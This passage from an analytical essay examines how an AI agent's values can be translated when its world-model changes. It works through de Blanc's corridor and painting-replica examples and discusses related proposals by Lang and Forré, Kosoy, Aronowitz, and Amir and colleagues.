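Utility doesn't appear in this sum. De Blanc wants the match to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structures, the match should be exact.

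### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

A program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the table, apart from tiny probabilities.

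| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end of the longer corridor and 0 everywhere else, which is what de Blanc thinks most plausible. (An agent that cared about its distance from the left end might prefer location 4.)

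The same map would translate any other goal. If the old goal was to stand at location 2, the new utility is 1 at location 2 and about 0.5 at location 3. If the old utilities were 1, 2, 3 and 4 from left to right, the new ones are about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

The match is rough in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from location 3 always leads to location 4, but the simulation through the old model gives this result a probability of only 0.36. The goal of standing at the right end isn't affected, because that end looks different from everywhere else, but an original and a perfect replica look the same and can't be told apart this way.

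### An original and a replica in both models

Suppose the agent in the painting case has seen whether the swap took place. From then on, its old model has two states, "original on the wall" and "replica on the wall". Keeping the picture leaves the state unchanged, and exchanging the pictures switches it. Both states produce the same view. The owner then installs a new model that identifies the pictures by catalogue number, so its states are "17 on the wall" and "18 on the wall". The original is number 17, but the new model doesn't contain this information.

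One possible map matches 17 with the original and 18 with the replica, and another does the reverse. Under either map, keeping the picture leaves the matched state as it is, exchanging the pictures switches it, and the view is the same. Both maps therefore give a mismatch of 0, the lowest possible. An even mixture of the two gives 8 bits (1 bit for each of two states, under each of two actions, in each direction). The method therefore ranks either definite match above the mixture but does not distinguish the correct match from the reversed one.

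A different measure of mismatch wouldn't help. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that de Blanc doesn't explain why he chose Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The choice could matter for the corridor, but in the painting case both maps reproduce every probability exactly, so any reasonable measure would score them equally.

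Suppose the owner also tells the agent which number is on the wall at the start. The table shows the results with the usual rewards and a fair coin for the swap. The penalty for an exchange is attached to the action, so it needs no translation.

| New model | Translated utility | What the agent does | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, correct map | original 1, replica 0 | keeps the original or recovers it | 9.4 |
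| Two states, reversed map | original 0, replica 1 | keeps the replica or hangs it | 0.4 |
| One state | 0.5 | always keeps the picture | 5 |

With the reversed map, an agent that starts with the original exchanges it at once and earns 0.8 in total, while an agent that starts with the replica earns nothing. The average is 0.4, far below the 5 earned by an agent that has forgotten about the swap.

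The reversed map does no harm if the agent also uses it to work out its state in the new model. An agent that believed the original was on the wall would then conclude that number 18 was on the wall. It would also assign the original's utility to number 18, so the two errors would cancel and it would rightly keep the picture. The errors do harm only when the agent learns its state from another source, such as the owner's catalogue.

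That other source could also break the tie. If the agent knows that the original is on the wall and reads that number 17 is on the wall, it can conclude that 17 is the original. In a gallery of 20 pictures that it can exchange separately, 2²⁰ maps fit equally well, but one scene described in both models is enough to identify the right map. De Blanc's criterion doesn't use this information, because it compares only how the models behave and not their current states.

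Each model could also include the swap itself, with one extra state in which the agent sees a swap and another in which it sees that no swap took place. These states look different, so the method would match them correctly. Keeping the picture after seeing no swap leads to "original on the wall" in the old model and "17 on the wall" in the new one. The reversed map would give this result zero probability, so its mismatch would be infinite.

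Both remedies depend on the agent still knowing which picture it has, and a reward-respecting summary of the old model can preserve that knowledge. But the new model must also have separate states for the two pictures, and the old rewards don't ensure this. If the new model was trained only to predict observations, it may have a single state for everything after the first step.

De Blanc's method then has to match that state with a mixture of the old ones. If the mixture gives the original probability p, the total mismatch is −2 log₂ p − 2 log₂(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.5, so the single state gets a utility of 0.5. The result would be the same if swaps happened in only 1% of lives, because the method gives every old state equal weight. A reward model fitted to data would instead predict 0.99.

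### Why a reward condition can't supply the translation

Since bisimulation matches only states with equal rewards, it might seem that a reward condition would rule out the reversed map. Let R₀ be the reward for having each picture on the wall in the old model and R₁ the corresponding reward in the new one. We could add this penalty to de Blanc's sum:

Σₓ | R₁(x) − Σₛ f(s | x) R₀(s) |

If R₁ is 1 for number 17 and 0 for number 18, the correct map has a penalty of 0 and the reversed map has a penalty of 2. This breaks the tie, but only because someone has supplied the rewards in the new model, which the translation was meant to produce.

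The method could instead treat R₁ as unknown and choose it together with f. For each map, R₁(x) would then equal the average of R₀ under that map, so the penalty would be 0 for both maps and they would tie again.

The reward condition can't start a translation, but it can extend a partial one if a few rewards are already known. If the agent knows that one picture is worth 1 and the other 0, learning that number 17 is worth 1 is enough to match it to the first picture. In a larger model, rewards for a handful of states might determine the matches for many others.

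The criterion therefore guards against losing distinctions when an agent compresses a model in which value is already defined. A designer who builds a detailed new model and translates the values into it can then use the reward condition when compressing it. If the designer compresses the model before translating the values, the compression may merge states that should have different values.

### Asking people again

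Instead of translating old values, a designer could ask people to judge events described by the new model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to interpret such judgments when people may be wrong about what happened. In one example, people watching a video think a robot hand has grasped a ball when the hand is only in front of the ball. Their approval makes sense given that belief, so a designer who knows what they believed can reward actual grasping.

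In this framework, an outcome's value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses the strengths they believe the features have. If the designer knows these beliefs, the feedback gives a set of equations for how much the person values each feature.

The equations may have more than one solution. Suppose a judge values a step with the original at v₁ and a step with the replica at v₂. If the judge hasn't seen whether the swap took place and considers both cases equally likely, the feedback is always (v₁ + v₂)/2. A score of 0.5 fits (v₁, v₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well, so the tie between the maps reappears. If the judge also sees one record without a swap and one with a swap, the scores are 1 and 0, and both values are known.

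Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations linearly span all the feature combinations that can occur. A designer who doesn't know the person's exact features may still be able to use a richer set, if a linear map translates it into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about the observations. They tentatively suggest looking for such features inside large pretrained models.

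This approach brings new information about value into the new model, so it isn't circular. But it needs both observations that show provenance and features that represent it.

### Rewards defined by what the agent could observe

A more radical solution is to define rewards so that they never need translating. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers agents that care about things they don't perceive directly, such as a donor in Dominica who wants to save a life in Africa but may never see the result. Kosoy wants to allow such goals but excludes rewards that depend on differences no experiment could reveal.

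Her first example shows why. A world has a starting state worth 0.5, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent knows what each state is worth, and no mistake is permanent, but it sees the same thing whatever happens.

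The agent can therefore never learn which action is better. If both hypotheses are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy is worth 5 on average. An agent that knew the truth would get 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9.5. More experience cannot narrow this gap, so Kosoy calls the problem unlearnable. She compares it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same way whether or not it exists.

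Kosoy's solution attaches rewards to instrumental states, which are essentially observation-predictive states. An instrumental reward function assigns each state a reward, and it must give a probabilistic mixture of states the average of their rewards.

Such a function has the same meaning in every model with the same actions and observations. In de Blanc's corridor, the reward could be the probability of seeing the right end after moving left and then right. In any corridor with at least three locations, this probability is 1 for an agent that starts at the right end and 0 for one that starts anywhere else. The agent can apply the definition to a corridor with four locations or five without searching for a map between the two models.

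Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function corresponds to an experiment that is certain to end, with a rule for scoring the results. The average score equals the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment may destroy what it measures. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see them, but the machinery then ruins them. The agent can learn which lever movements work by looking occasionally, then leave the shutter closed and produce paperclips that it never sees.

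By this standard, preferring an original to a perfect replica isn't a legitimate reward. The histories h_N and h_S have the same instrumental state, so an instrumental reward function has to assign them the same value. Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's translation generally yields an instrumental reward function. It doesn't in the painting case if the new model has two states, because the correct map and the reversed one each give those states different utilities, even though no experiment can tell them apart.

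A defender of provenance can reply that the agent in the painting case did observe a difference, because its first observation showed whether the swap took place. The agent also knows what each exchange does. In Kosoy's unlearnable example, by contrast, the agent never sees any evidence about the reward.

Kosoy's framework allows this reply, since she also describes semi-instrumental reward functions, R(h, μ), which depend on both the observed history h and the current instrumental state μ. In the painting case, μ is the same whichever picture is on the wall, but h contains the swap and all the exchanges, so the reward can be 1 for the original and 0 for the replica.

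Kosoy warns that an agent may permanently lose the ability to estimate a semi-instrumental reward if it forgets its history. This happens when an observation-predictive summary merges h_N and h_S.

Kosoy prefers the narrower class because the wider one allows too much. Any policy, however foolish, is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as the agent has followed that policy. We could then infer very little about an agent's behavior from knowing that it is goal-directed. This is a good reason not to treat every function of history as a sensible goal, but it isn't a strong objection to valuing an original, because that preference has a short definition and many people seem to have it.

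Defining rewards by histories avoids the circle. The rule that identifies the picture on the wall from the first observation and the number of exchanges uses only observations and actions, so it still applies under a new set of hidden states. De Blanc mentions defining utility by what the agent perceives, but finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent may manipulate its inputs instead of changing that world.

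The painting rule has this weakness. If a dealer offers to replace the original while the camera is off, the agent's record will still show no swap and an even number of exchanges. An agent rewarded according to that record loses no reward by accepting. A new camera that produces different observations would also make the rule unusable as it stands, and de Blanc lists replacing sensors as an open problem.

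### Values in the division of possibilities

The argument that the reward condition is circular assumes that values come first and that the division of the world into states should serve them. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this assumption is wrong for humans, because how we divide up possibilities is itself part of what we value.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes the dietary laws matter. But when she plans a meal, she still begins by asking whether to have meat or dairy, which can lead to a different dinner than if she began by asking whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks that Masha is ambivalent, with some of her old values surviving in the distinctions she draws. On the usual view, Masha's values have changed and her way of thinking hasn't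 yet adjusted.

Aronowitz contrasts Masha with an artificial agent designed to escape from mazes. Its designer chooses the reward first, then looks for the set of states that best balances the quality of the agent's plans against the computation needed to make them. Given the reward and the environment, the states contain no further information about what the agent values. Human distinctions, however, also come from language, culture and personal history. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, while German speakers did not. It may also be reasonable for old distinctions to persist, because updating every distinction whenever a value changed would take a lot of effort.

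An agent that uses bisimulation is like the maze agent. Its blocks come from its rewards and transition probabilities, so they can't be an independent source of value. Aronowitz's argument applies more naturally to the people whose values a designer wants to carry over. If a collector always asks whether a picture is an original, that habit is evidence that provenance matters to them, even if no stated reward depends on it. A designer could then require the new model to keep originals and replicas separate.

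But a division alone doesn't show which side is better. A collector may separate originals from replicas in the same way as a dealer who prefers to sell originals and hang replicas. Knowing that the states "17 on the wall" and "18 on the wall" must remain separate would prevent the averaging in the one-state model, but it wouldn't rule out the reversed map.

Aronowitz's view also leaves open whether to preserve an inherited distinction. She argues that a person whose explicit values conflict with their way of dividing the world can revise either one. For example, someone who picks up distinctions about birds from a brother may gain a reason to start caring about birds. Values and states are therefore adjusted to fit each other, rather than values strictly determining states. This adjustment still starts from distinctions the person already has, so their upbringing and habits partly determine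 which values they end up with. It also requires a way to recognise the old distinctions in the new model.

### States derived from goals

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, go further and derive the states from the goal, so the agent doesn't need a list of states beforehand. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same telic state if the goal ranks them equally.

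*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes a person choosing a route to a park. If the only goal is to get there, all the routes belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate state.

If a collector prefers experiences in which the original stays on the wall, the definition separates them from otherwise identical experiences with a replica, because the collector's goal already includes provenance. Amir and colleagues take the goal as given, along with the possible observations and actions. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining what the agent can perceive and do. They suggest that goals may shape perception too, but don't derive the observations from goals.

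Their experiment with rats shows how much has to be specified in advance. The rats smelled an odour, then chose between two wells that differed in how much sugary liquid they delivered and how soon. Amir and colleagues scored each rat's experience by the amount of liquid, the delay and the side chosen, then looked for the weights on these three factors that best fitted the rat's behaviour. The weights on amount and delay were larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random. This is evidence about which of the three factors mattered to the rats, but the method couldn't have revealed a goal that depended on anything else.

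Telic states can also lose provenance when the goal depends on it. In the rat analysis, two experiences of the same length share a state if they have the same score so far. Suppose the score counts the steps that began with the original on the wall. An agent that saw no swap and kept the picture twice has a score of 2. An agent that kept the picture once and then exchanged it for the replica also has a score of 2, but the replica is now on the wall. The two experiences share a telic state, but bisimulation would separate them because the next step will add 1 to the first score and nothing to the second. Amir and colleagues note that telic states discard information and needn't be Markov.

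In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir and colleagues point out a "vicious circularity" in explaining where goals come from: if an agent's goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to choose its goals. Appealing to preferences about preferences only raises the question of where those came from. The paper proposes choosing goals partly by telic-controllability, a property that would be useful for any goal. A goal has this property if the agent can reach all of its telic states through a limited number of small changes in policy.

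Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, give an algorithm for finding such goals. In their example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a region on the right while avoiding one on the left. At first, a small change in policy can make either region the more likely destination. When the right-hand region moves further away, the required change becomes too large. The algorithm then adds an intermediate region to aim for, ranked between the starting point and the final target.

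The algorithm is a sensible way to break a difficult goal into manageable steps, but it can't determine what to value, because it takes the agent's current goal as input and returns a modified version. The controllability test checks only whether the agent can reach each telic state, not which states it prefers. A goal and its exact opposite divide experiences into the same telic states, so either both pass or both fail.

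In the example, the states of an agent that wanted to finish on the left and avoid the right would be just as controllable. Indifference to everything would trivially satisfy the criterion because it has only one state, although Amir and colleagues would count its lack of detail against it. Preferring the original painting and preferring the replica are equally controllable goals, so the agent must get the direction of its preference from somewhere else.
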